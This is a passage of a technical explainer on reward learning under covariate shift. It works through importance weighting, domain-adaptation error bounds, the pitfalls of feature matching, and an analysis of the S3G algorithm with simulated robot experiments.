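\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),r)\big] &= \sum_x p_{\text{labeled}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{labeled}}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),r)\mid x\big]\\
&= \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),r)\mid x\big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[\ell(f(x),r)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The old probabilities cancel in the second line. The third line requires covariate shift, meaning that $p(r\mid x)$ is the same in both conditions. The derivation also requires overlap, because an input that never occurs in the labeled data contributes nothing to the first sum, no matter how common it is in the new conditions.

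For the robot with opaque cups, the images from the lab and from homes match, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The model still outputs 0.8 where it should output 0.4.

Engineers rarely know the two distributions, but they can estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being new, the weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9. At 99% the weight is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999, so a small error in the classifier's probability can cause a large error in the weight. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy by Rhodes and colleagues (2020), who create a chain of intermediate datasets between the two conditions, estimate the smaller density ratio between each pair of neighbors, and multiply these ratios.

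### When the weights change the answer

Even with unlimited data, weights matter if the model cannot represent the true reward. Shimodaira made this argument in 2000 for models with a fixed number of parameters, as Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) recount in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*

Suppose a robot carries soup at one of four speeds. Speed 1 takes too long and speed 4 spills the soup. Most labeled trials are slow and most new ones are fast. An engineer uses least squares to fit a straight line that predicts reward from speed.

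| Speed | True reward | Share of labeled trials | Share of new trials | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 5% | 0.54 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 2 | 45% | 5% | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 45% | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 5% | 45% | 2.51 | 0.54 |

The unweighted line slopes upward because the reward rises from speed 1 to speed 2, where most of the labels are. More labels in the same proportions would give the same line. Weighting slow trials by 1/9 and fast trials by 9 makes the line slope downward and reduces the mean squared error in the new conditions from 2.89 to 0.74.

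The weighted line has its largest error at speed 1, which is now rare. A robot using this line to choose its speed would pick speed 1 and get no reward. The weights reduce the average error over the unlabeled data, but training shifts a policy toward inputs with high scores. Some methods for language models therefore recompute the weights as the policy changes.

A parabola would fit all four speeds exactly, with or without weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the method can represent the true function, the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to it. Otherwise, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the labeled conditions, and the weighted fit to the best one for the new conditions. Larger models can represent more functions, which may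 help explain why they often perform better under covariate shift.

### When a few examples dominate

Weighting makes estimates less precise. If examples are independent and equally noisy, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples. This number is the effective sample size. With 1,000 labeled trials in the soup example, it is 123.

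Now suppose that only 1% of the labeled trials are fast, while 90% of the new ones still are. Each of the ten fast trials has a weight of 90, and each of the other 990 has a weight of about 0.1. The effective sample size is about 12. Each fast trial carries 9% of the total weight, so one wrong label among them could noticeably change the reward model.

Engineers can calculate the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, before fitting anything, because its formula contains no rewards. In large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about $n/C^2$, where $C$ is the factor in Tang and colleagues' error bound.

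Kimura and Hino compare two ways to limit the largest weights. Flattened weights are $w(x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Relative weights use a mixture of both distributions in the denominator:

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{labeled}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}.$$

A relative weight can never exceed $1/\alpha$. In the example with ten fast trials, the results are as follows:

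| Method | Weight of a fast trial | Weight of a slow trial | Fast trials' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 90 | 0.10 | 90% | 12 |
| Flattened, $\alpha=0.5$ | 9.5 | 0.32 | 23% | 168 |
| Relative, $\alpha=0.1$ | 9.1 | 0.11 | 45% | 48 |

Both remedies bring back some bias because they give fast trials less than the 90% of the weight they should have. To choose $\alpha$, engineers can use importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the loss on each held-out labeled example by its full weight. Under covariate shift, this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error in the new conditions, but here the estimate would depend mainly on the same ten trials. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which weighted estimates were consistently too low.

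### Weighting in a learned feature space

Some variation in the weights serves no purpose. If homes are darker than the lab, dark images receive high weights even when brightness has no effect on the reward. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, try to remove this variation in three steps, each with separate data:

- A network learns from labeled examples to reduce each input to a few features that predict the label.
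- A classifier learns to distinguish old inputs from new ones using only those features, which gives the weights.
- A predictor trains on the features of labeled examples with these weights.

The true weight of a set of features is the average of the original weights over all labeled inputs that share those features, so weight differences that come only from brightness average out. In a simple model that Jiao and colleagues analyze, using ordinary weights instead of feature weights multiplies the main term of the excess error by $1+\tau^2/3$ for each irrelevant input variable that shifts, where $\tau$ measures the size of the shift on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten such variables, each with $\tau=0.9$, that term is about 11 times as large.

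The theory assumes that the features keep everything in the input that helps predict the label. In experiments on six datasets, the method was more accurate than three variants that lacked one or more of its parts. On Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources, its accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 67.2% with ordinary weights on the same kind of features and 66.7% without weights. With ordinary weights and no learned features, accuracy was 37.0%, so the features mattered much more than the weights.

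The method did worse when the researchers started from a network already trained on a large image collection, falling behind all ten alternatives on three of the four sources. On one of them, photographs from Amazon, it reached 85.9%, while ordinary training with no adaptation reached 95.8%. This comparison is more relevant to reward models, which developers usually build from pretrained networks. However, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs may not satisfy covariate shift.

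### Weights in heavily trained networks

A large network may be able to fit every training label. Weights determine which training errors a model should avoid first, so they may have little effect on a model that makes none.

Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training networks to distinguish 5,000 cat pictures from 5,000 dog pictures, with class weights that favored one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most weights. After a majority vote over nine random starts for each weight, an average of 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image. Among models with the same class weights but different random starts, 78% agreed.

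The theory that motivated the experiment concerns linear models trained on classes that a straight boundary can separate. As training continues, the model's boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Reweighting the examples doesn't change which boundary the model approaches, because that depends on where the examples are.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularization, the weights' effect depends on the strength of the penalty, and the weighting identity does not determine how strong the penalty should be.

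*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated these experiments on a smaller scale. With weights of up to 128 to 1, the models converged to similar predictions after about 230 passes, and L2 regularization again restored some of the weights' effect.

Both studies weighted examples by class, whereas covariate shift calls for weights that depend on the input. Vo also tested covariate shift by training networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and changing the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, between training and testing. Weighting produced negligible gains, which Vo interprets as a sign that it has inherent difficulties with complex data. But the test is uninformative, because even a model trained without any shift had a validation accuracy of about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

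A reward model fitted to comparisons also uses a classification loss, so reweighting its training examples could lose its effect if training continued until the model predicted every rater's choice correctly.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Feature matching has a different theoretical basis, a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It applies to classifiers, such as a reward model that labels each attempt a success or a failure. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration. Then every classifier $h$ in the set satisfies

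$$e_{\text{new}}(h) \le e_{\text{labeled}}(h) + D + e^*.$$

The first term on the right is the classifier's error rate in the labeled conditions. The divergence $D$ measures how differently two classifiers from the set can disagree in the two conditions:

$$D = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|P_{\text{labeled}}(h\ne h') - P_{\text{new}}(h\ne h')\big|.$$

The last term, $e^*$, is the sum of the two error rates of the best shared classifier $h^*$, the one for which that sum is lowest. If a reward model has an error rate of 5% in the lab, $D$ is 10% and $e^*$ is 4%, its error rate in homes is at most 19%.

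The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$:

- If $h$ is wrong about a new input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $e_{\text{new}}(h)$ is at most $P_{\text{new}}(h\ne h^*)+e_{\text{new}}(h^*)$.
- By the definition of $D$, $P_{\text{new}}(h\ne h^*)$ is at most $P_{\text{labeled}}(h\ne h^*)+D$.
- When the two disagree about a labeled input, at least one of them is wrong. So $P_{\text{labeled}}(h\ne h^*)$ is at most $e_{\text{labeled}}(h)+e_{\text{labeled}}(h^*)$.

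Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* that engineers can estimate $D$ from unlabeled inputs by testing how well a classifier distinguishes the two conditions. Estimating $e^*$ requires labels from the new conditions. Most of the bounds in the survey contain a term that can't be estimated without such labels.

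Some labels from the new conditions would help. An analysis by Ben-David and colleagues suggests that once engineers have about $V/A^2$ new labels, they should ignore the old ones. Here $A$ is the sum of $D$, its margin of error and $e^*$, and $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. If $V$ is 100 and $A$ is 0.2, the threshold is about 2,500 new labels.

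### Why covariate shift plus one condition is not enough

The bound guarantees a low error in the new conditions if the lab error, $D$ and $e^*$ are all small. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, even under covariate shift, neither a small $D$ nor a small $e^*$ is enough on its own. Redko and colleagues include these impossibility results in their survey.

A version of the plant-watering problem illustrates both results. Suppose the lab has only ordinary plants, which all need water, and a home has only cacti, which may or may not need it. No input occurs in both places, so no input can have one label in the lab and another in the home, and covariate shift holds.

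- **Small $e^*$ only.** Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain all four rules for watering or skipping each kind of plant. One of them is right in both places, so $e^*=0$. But two rules that differ only on cacti never disagree in the lab and always disagree in the home, so $D=1$.
- **Small $D$ only.** Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only "water everything" and "water nothing". These rules disagree about every plant in both places, so $D=0$. If cacti need no water, each rule is always wrong in one place and always right in the other, so $e^*=1$.

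The earlier impossibility argument applies in both cases, and importance weighting can't help because the lab has no cacti to weight.

### Why matched features can mislead

Engineers can make $D$ smaller by changing the features that the classifier receives. In domain-adversarial training, one network turns inputs into features. From those features, a second network predicts the label and a third predicts whether the input is old or new. Training adjusts the feature network to make the second network more accurate and the third less accurate. If this succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both conditions, which is called an invariant representation. Researchers have also trained language reward models this way.

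In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao warns that matching features can reduce $D$ while increasing $e^*$. A different group (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs an extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Labeled inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and new inputs between 1 and 2. An input counts as a success if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so one simple rule classifies every input correctly in both conditions.

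Adding 1 to every labeled input and subtracting 1 from every new one spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match exactly. But successes lie above 0.5 in the labeled conditions and below 0.5 in the new ones, so a classifier that makes no errors in the labeled conditions gets every new case wrong. The matching created this concept shift, since the original inputs satisfied the covariate shift assumption.

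The success rate in that example is 50% in both conditions. When success rates differ, perfect matching makes some error unavoidable. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of lab trials and 30% of home trials. Its reward model makes no errors in the lab and uses invariant features, which have the same distribution in both places. The model labels 90% of lab trials successes, so it also labels 90% of home trials successes. Only 30% of home trials succeed, so the model is wrong about at least 60% of them, and at least two-thirds of the home trials it labels successes are failures.

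Success rates will usually differ between the lab and the home, because engineers send a robot to practice in places where it still performs badly. Practice should raise its success rate. But if the engineers keep matching the features to the same lab data, the model will still classify 90% of home trials as successes, whether the robot actually succeeds in 30% or 80% of them, so the average reward could not show any improvement.

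Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound, which holds when the labels differ more between conditions than the features do:

$$e_{\text{labeled}} + e_{\text{new}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\text{labels}} - d_{\text{features}}\big)^2.$$

Each $d$ is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. With perfectly matched features and success rates of 90% and 30%, $d_{\text{labels}}$ is 0.54, so the theorem guarantees that the two error rates add up to at least 0.15. This bound is loose, since the direct count gives 0.60. For the reversed labels in the previous example, the theorem's bound is 0. However, the theorem also covers imperfectly matched features. It shows that if success rates differ greatly, both errors can be small only if the features differ too.

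Zhao and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to transfer digit recognition from a labeled image collection to a new one. Accuracy on the new collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labeled collection kept rising. The digits occur with different frequencies in the two collections, so the decline is consistent with the theory, though it could have other causes. An engineer without labels for the new collection would not know when to stop training.

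One possible correction is to reweight the lab trials to match the success rate in homes. In the robot example, successes would get a weight of $0.3/0.9$, or 1/3, and failures a weight of $0.7/0.1$, or 7. But this requires knowing that the success rate in homes is 30%.

Kimura and Hino describe a method that can estimate the success rate in new conditions from a classifier's outputs there and its error rates in the old conditions. The door-opening robot's home recordings fit a success rate of either 61% or 80%. This method would give 80%, which is right only if successes look the same in the home as they did in the old conditions, and failures do too.

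### What unlabeled data cannot check

Each method relies on an assumption about the missing rewards:

| Method | What engineers can check with unlabeled data | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Whether the inputs overlap and whether a few examples dominate | The same input earns the same expected reward in both conditions |
| Weights on learned features | Whether the features overlap and whether a few examples dominate | The features keep everything relevant to the reward, and the same features earn the same expected reward |
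| Feature matching | Whether the features match | The same features imply the same chance of success, so overall success rates must be equal if the match is perfect |
| Feature matching after correcting the success rate | Whether the features match the reweighted lab data | Successes look the same in both conditions, and so do failures |

A few new labels can expose a serious violation. In the case with success rates of 90% and 30%, a random sample of 20 home trials would contain at least 12 errors on average.

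## A simulated robot experiment that infers reward from the agent's own behavior

Semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), the first practical algorithm for this problem, treats the behavior of a policy trained in the lab as a demonstration and infers the reward from it. Reweighting and feature matching instead fit the reward model to measured rewards. Finn and colleagues introduced S3G in the same 2016 paper that formally defined labeled and unlabeled MDPs. Both Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei's group had already suggested the topic as a research direction.

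### The algorithm

As before, $L$ is the set of labeled MDPs and $U$ the unlabeled set. S3G works as follows:

1. Train a policy $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ on the true reward in $L$.
2. Run this policy in $L$ and record its attempts, called lab trials here.
3. Run another policy, $\pi_\theta$, in $U$ and record its trials.
4. Update a reward model $\tilde R_\phi$ to raise the scores of lab trials relative to those of other trials.
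5. Update $\pi_\theta$ to earn more of the learned reward in $U$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, then keep $\pi_\theta$.

S3G uses the measured rewards only in step 1. It does not use them to fit the reward model, even though the label on a failed attempt from early in the lab training would show what reward bad behavior receives.

Steps 3 to 5 come from *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), an earlier method for learning from demonstrations. It infers a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, while training a policy to minimize it. In the paper's simulated tests, the demonstrations already came from a policy trained on a known cost instead of a human expert. S3G builds its method on demonstrations of this kind.

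### From behavior to reward

Let $\tau$ be the sequence of states and actions in one trial, and $R(\tau)$ the total reward. S3G assumes that the lab policy produces each trial with probability

$$p(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_\tau \exp(R(\tau)).$$

Suppose a robot can take three routes, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to $Z = 11.11$, so the robot takes the routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. An observer can infer differences in reward from how often the robot takes each route. If it takes one route twice as often as another, that route's total reward is higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

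This model follows from training the lab policy to maximize its expected reward plus its entropy, with no discounting. For any distribution $q$ over trials,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)]+H(q)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\big(R(\tau)-\ln q(\tau)\big)=\ln Z-\sum_\tau q(\tau)\ln\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $q=p$, so the best distribution is $p$. The S3G paper prints a minus sign before the entropy. With the usual definition of entropy, that sign would favor a policy that always does the same thing, but the paper describes a policy that acts randomly when its options are about equally good.

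The formula also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, the probability of a trial also depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

To fit the reward model, S3G makes the lab trials as probable as possible. With $N$ lab trials $\tau_i$ and $M$ comparison trials $\tau_j$, it maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde R_\phi(\tau_i)-\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}\right).$$

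Here $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability of the trial under the policy that produced it. The formula uses averages, as in *Guided Cost Learning*, but the S3G paper prints the first term as a plain sum. With a sum, adding ever larger constants to every score would raise the objective without limit.

The expression inside the logarithm estimates $Z$ by importance sampling. In the example with three routes, if the policy takes each route a third of the time, one trial gives an estimate of $7.39\times3$, $2.72\times3$ or $1\times3$, which is about 22.2, 8.2 or 3. These average 11.11, but a single trial can be far off. If the policy instead takes the routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, every trial gives about 11.11. The estimate becomes more precise as the policy fits the current learned reward better.

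Few trials from $U$ exist at the start, so S3G also includes the lab trials in the comparison set. *Guided Cost Learning* gives another reason to include demonstrations. Without them, the objective often became unbounded with small batches, because the model could keep raising the demonstrations' scores without increasing the estimate of $Z$.

The gradient of the objective shows how each update changes the scores:

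$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla\tilde R_\phi(\tau_i)-\sum_j w_j\nabla\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j), \qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_j))/q(\tau_j)}{\sum_k\exp(\tilde R_\phi(\tau_k))/q(\tau_k)}.$$

The first term raises the scores of lab trials, and the second lowers the scores of comparison trials, especially high-scoring ones that the policy rarely produces.

### Training the new policy

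The new policy maximizes the learned reward plus its own entropy:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mathcal{M}\in U}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\tilde R_\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]+H(\pi_\theta).$$

Again, the paper prints a minus sign before the entropy.

Finn and colleagues optimize this objective with mirror descent guided policy search. The algorithm trains a simple controller for each starting condition, using linear approximations of the dynamics that it fits to recent trials. It then trains one neural network to imitate all the controllers, and keeps each new controller close to that network. This takes hundreds of trials, which is few enough to run on a physical robot.

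Because the reward model and the policy are trained together, the learned reward can act as a curriculum. Early on, the policy performs poorly, so the reward model can easily distinguish its behavior from the lab trials. As the policy improves, the reward model must rely on subtler differences.

### Why varied lab trials help

The entropy term makes the lab trials more varied. If every lab trial crossed a low obstacle at a height of 0.25, the reward model couldn't distinguish a reward for reaching the goal from a reward for passing at that height. A preference for 0.25 would be harmful when the obstacle is taller. If the trials cross at many heights and all reach the goal, the model is less likely to learn a preference for any one height.

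Finn and colleagues give this kind of reason for the entropy term, but they did not run S3G without it. The best evidence comes from a toy problem with a known answer in *Guided Cost Learning*. The method recovered the correct distribution of trials only when it used both the entropy term and the importance weights.

### Four simulated tasks

The experiments used a physics simulator. In the obstacle task, a point robot moves around an obstacle to a goal. In both reacher tasks, a two-link arm moves its tip to a target. The half-cheetah, a running robot with six joints, has to jump over a wall with gravity at 10% of normal.

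| Task | What changes | Labeled conditions | Unlabeled conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacle height | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reacher | Mass of the arm | $7\times10^{-9}$ to $7\times10^{1}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ to $7\times10^{3}$ |
| Vision reacher | Target position | A limited area | A wider area |
| Half-cheetah | Wall height | 0.2 meters | 0.5 meters |

The robot succeeds at the first three tasks if it gets within 5 centimeters of the goal. To succeed, the half-cheetah has to clear the wall completely.

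In the vision task, the policy and the reward model receive a color image of the scene from the first time step instead of the target's coordinates. Their image-processing layers start from the lab policy's. S3G performed about equally well whether or not it continued to train these layers.

Finn and colleagues compared S3G with the unchanged lab policy, a policy trained in $U$ on a reward model fitted by regression, and an oracle trained on the true reward. The regression model had the same architecture as S3G's reward model, so network size or design can't explain a difference between those two methods.

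| Task | Lab policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reacher | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Vision reacher | 69% | Below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

The results for the obstacle, reacher and half-cheetah tasks are averages over three random seeds. The paper does not give the number of seeds for the vision reacher.

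### What the success rates measure

S3G did better than the lab policy on every task, by 14 points on the obstacle task and 23 on each of the others. This is good evidence that practice without measured rewards can help, at least in these simulators. But S3G also had more experience. On the obstacle task, it used 300 unlabeled trials in addition to the 250 labeled trials that both methods used.

Reward regression did better than using the lab policy directly by 17 points on the half-cheetah, but worse by 36 points on the obstacle task and 15 on the reacher. These results are less encouraging than the paper's text, in which Finn and colleagues write that regression is often more effective than the lab policy.

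The half-cheetah also had an advantage because regression, S3G and the oracle all started from the lab policy. The paper doesn't mention this for the other tasks. If the policies for those tasks started from scratch, they had to relearn the whole task from the learned reward, which is harder than improving a policy that already works in some conditions.

S3G beat the oracle on two tasks, by 43 points on the obstacle task and 18 on the reacher task. Finn and colleagues attribute the difference to shaping, meaning that the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. More accurate reward predictions can't explain it, because the oracle used the true reward.

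Their explanation is plausible. The policy optimizer needs a reward that changes smoothly, such as one based on distance to the goal. But if the goal is behind an obstacle, the robot has to move away from the goal for a while to get around. With a distance reward, it may instead learn to press against the obstacle, close to the goal but never reaching it. A reward inferred from lab trials could favor going around, because the robot did so in those trials.

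The oracle was also trained on fewer trials: 250 on the obstacle task and 300 on the reacher, compared with 550 and 1,100 for S3G, including the lab trials. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of shaping.

The oracle's poor results also mean that regression may have failed mainly because the true reward was hard to optimize, rather than because the model predicted it badly. On the obstacle task, regression succeeded 29% of the time and the oracle 36%, so even a perfect copy of the true reward might have produced a policy about as bad as the oracle's. Comparing predicted and true rewards in the simulator on the trials in $U$ could have settled this, but the paper reports only success rates.

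These success rates also combine performance in the labeled and unlabeled settings, because Finn and colleagues tested each policy over a range that included both. A rate of 65% therefore does not mean that the lab policy cleared the tall obstacle 65% of the time.

Like the obstacle task, the half-cheetah task departs from the formal definition by testing a height absent from the lab. The reacher task is closer to the definition. Its labeled masses span ten orders of magnitude, and the unlabeled masses extend that range by two more.

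In another respect, the tasks are easier than moving from a lab to a home. The goal stays the same, and on the non-visual tasks the reward model receives the same kinds of measurements in both conditions. The policy also doesn't always need to adjust to each new condition, because a robot that jumps high enough for a 0.5-meter wall can usually clear a lower one with the same jump.

### How S3G can reward looking like the lab

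Unlike reward regression, S3G has a way to correct its mistakes. If the model overrates some state in $U$, the policy learns to go there. The resulting trials enter the comparison set, and the next update lowers their scores. But S3G has no information about whether a trial in $U$ succeeded, so it also lowers the scores of successful trials. A successful trial keeps a high score only if the model bases its scores on what that trial shares with the lab trials.

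A theoretical result shows where this can lead. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, prove that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a particular kind of discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's own trials. Its estimate of the probability that a trial is a demonstration is

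$$D(\tau)=\frac{\exp(\tilde R(\tau))/Z}{\exp(\tilde R(\tau))/Z+q(\tau)}.$$

AIRL later used a similar formula for single steps. The best discriminator satisfies $\exp(\tilde R(\tau))/Z=p_{\text{demo}}(\tau)$, where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations. The ideal learned reward is therefore the log of a trial's probability under $p_{\text{demo}}$, plus a constant.

In S3G, the demonstrations are lab trials. Suppose a robot's camera always shows a kitchen in homes and never in the lab. Then no home trial could occur in the lab, so the ideal learned reward for every home trial is minus infinity, whether or not the robot succeeded. More data and a more flexible network would bring the model closer to this useless solution.

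The problem comes from the trials that S3G uses to estimate $Z$. The lab policy could choose only among trials that were possible in the lab, so a correct $Z$ for its behavior would include only those. S3G also includes trials from $U$ and treats their absence from the lab as evidence that they are bad. This helps when the lab policy could have hit an obstacle but avoided it, but it is misleading when a trial is absent only because the lab lacks the setting for it, such as a kitchen.

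A small example shows how success can lose its influence on the learned reward. Let

$$\tilde R=\alpha g+\beta b,$$

where $g$ is 1 if the trial succeeds and $b$ is 1 if it takes place in the lab. Suppose that every lab trial succeeds, that lab trials make up half of the comparison set, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start at zero. For simplicity, all comparison trials have the same initial weight.

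If the robot succeeds in 20% of home trials, 60% of the comparison trials are successes. The gradient is $1-0.6=0.4$ for $\alpha$ and $1-0.5=0.5$ for $\beta$. Training raises both rewards, but the reward for being in the lab rises slightly faster than the reward for success. If the robot succeeds in 90% of home trials, the gradient for $\alpha$ is only 0.05, while the gradient for $\beta$ is still 0.5.

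A large $\beta$ also keeps the model from learning much about success. At $\beta=5$, each home trial has about 1/148 of the weight of a lab trial. Even if only 20% of home trials succeed, the gradient for $\alpha$ falls from 0.4 to about 0.005. Location already accounts for the lab trials, so the model learns little from the robot's failures.

If nothing the robot does can change $b$, the term $\beta b$ doesn't affect which home trial scores highest, but success earns too little reward to guide the policy. If the robot can make its surroundings look more like the lab, for example by pointing its camera at a plain wall, it may learn to do that instead of the task.

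### Why the experiments do not expose this weakness

In three of the four tasks, the reward model's inputs reveal little about the difference between $L$ and $U$. They omit the height of the obstacle, the mass of the arm and the height of the wall, but include positions and velocities, which can give indirect clues. For example, a heavy arm moves differently from a light one, and a robot blocked at a height of 0.4 can't be facing an obstacle 0.2 high. These clues depend on what the robot does and don't appear in every frame the way a kitchen would.

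The vision reacher gives the reward model more information, because the image shows where the target is. If the target lies outside the labeled area, the model could use its position to recognize an unlabeled trial. S3G still succeeded 92% of the time, so this cue did not prevent learning. But some unlabeled targets may also lie inside the labeled area, and the rest of the scene is the same, so the experiment doesn't show how S3G would perform if the whole background changed.

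Studies of imitation learning show more clearly what a visible cue can do. Many imitation methods, like AIRL, take the agent's reward from a discriminator. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) uses the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an observation came from the expert. If $D$ is 0.5, the reward is 0.69. If an irrelevant cue lets the discriminator assign $D = 0.01$ to every observation from the agent, the reward is about 0.01 whatever the agent does.

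In *SeMAIL* (2023), an expert and an agent performed the same running task in front of different video backgrounds. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the background in its representation of the scene, and its discriminator assigned a near-zero probability that the agent's behavior came from the expert. The agent therefore received almost no useful reward and performed poorly. SeMAIL separated the running body from the background, which brought the probability close to 0.5 and gave the agent a reward it could learn from.

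The cue can be much smaller than a background. Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. With ordinary adversarial imitation, the arms could lift a block, but they failed when the scene also contained two irrelevant blocks. An improved version of the method performed worse when the expert's gripper was a different color from the agent's, even though the researchers had varied the training images to make the discriminator more robust.

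They also explain why the problem can get worse as training succeeds. A beginner's behavior is easy to distinguish from an expert's. As the agent improves, the difference shrinks, and the discriminator relies more on irrelevant features. The same happens in the example above when the home success rate rises from 20% to 90%.

### Hiding the lab from the reward model

Żołna and colleagues address this by showing the discriminator data that contain irrelevant cues but no information about the task. They often use the first frames of each trial, because neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet. If the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, the algorithm reverses the discriminator's training objective on them so that the discriminator unlearns the cues. The researchers also end an agent's trial early once its behavior starts to look successful, which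 keeps successes more common in the expert's data than in the agent's.

With both changes, the method matched the expert on all four of its main tasks. It also learned to lift the block despite the different gripper color, and did better than the expert.

Engineers could try something similar with S3G by using the first frames from the lab and from homes. This would work only if those frames differ in ways that do not matter for the task. If shirts start half folded in the lab but crumpled in homes, the algorithm would also unlearn a difference that matters. It might not unlearn cues that appear later in a trial, such as another room the robot enters.

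Matching the features of lab and home trials would be riskier, because the lab trials come from a trained policy and mostly succeed, while early home trials may mostly fail. Perfect matching would then remove the difference between success and failure along with the difference between the rooms, as with the success rates of 90% and 30% in the previous section. Żołna and colleagues tried a method of this kind, which Stadie and colleagues had developed for demonstrations filmed from another viewpoint, and found that it did not adequately remove irrelevant cues.

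*Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) instead limits how much information the learned features carry about where a recording came from. The method learned from a small set of demonstrations even when the expert and the agent had different surroundings and bodies.

### Physical tests and later methods

Finn and colleagues released their code and thought S3G would probably be feasible on a physical robot. There appears to be no test of S3G on one and no published replication of their results.

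The closest evidence from a physical robot comes from *Guided Cost Learning*, which used human demonstrations. The researchers guided the arm of a PR2 research robot through 25 to 30 examples of each of two tasks, placing a plate in a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. They then changed the position of the rack or the cup. In one version, the robot kept updating its cost function while practicing with the new position, and in the other, it trained a new policy on the cost function it had already learned.

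| Task | Cost updated during practice | Learned cost reused |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring result supports continuing to learn the reward in the new conditions, as S3G does. It also suggests that the reward model is less reusable than the policy's success implies. The researchers describe the learned costs for complex tasks as local, meaning they explain the demonstrations but may not work in very different situations. If S3G's rewards are equally local, a robot that practiced successfully in one home may need to learn its reward again in the next.

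The same paper anticipated the problem of visual cues. It described an attempt to learn costs directly from images, in which the data did not narrow down the possible costs enough. It also noted that images from human demonstrations can look very different from those recorded during the robot's own attempts, partly because a person is holding the arm, and suggested domain adaptation methods as a remedy.

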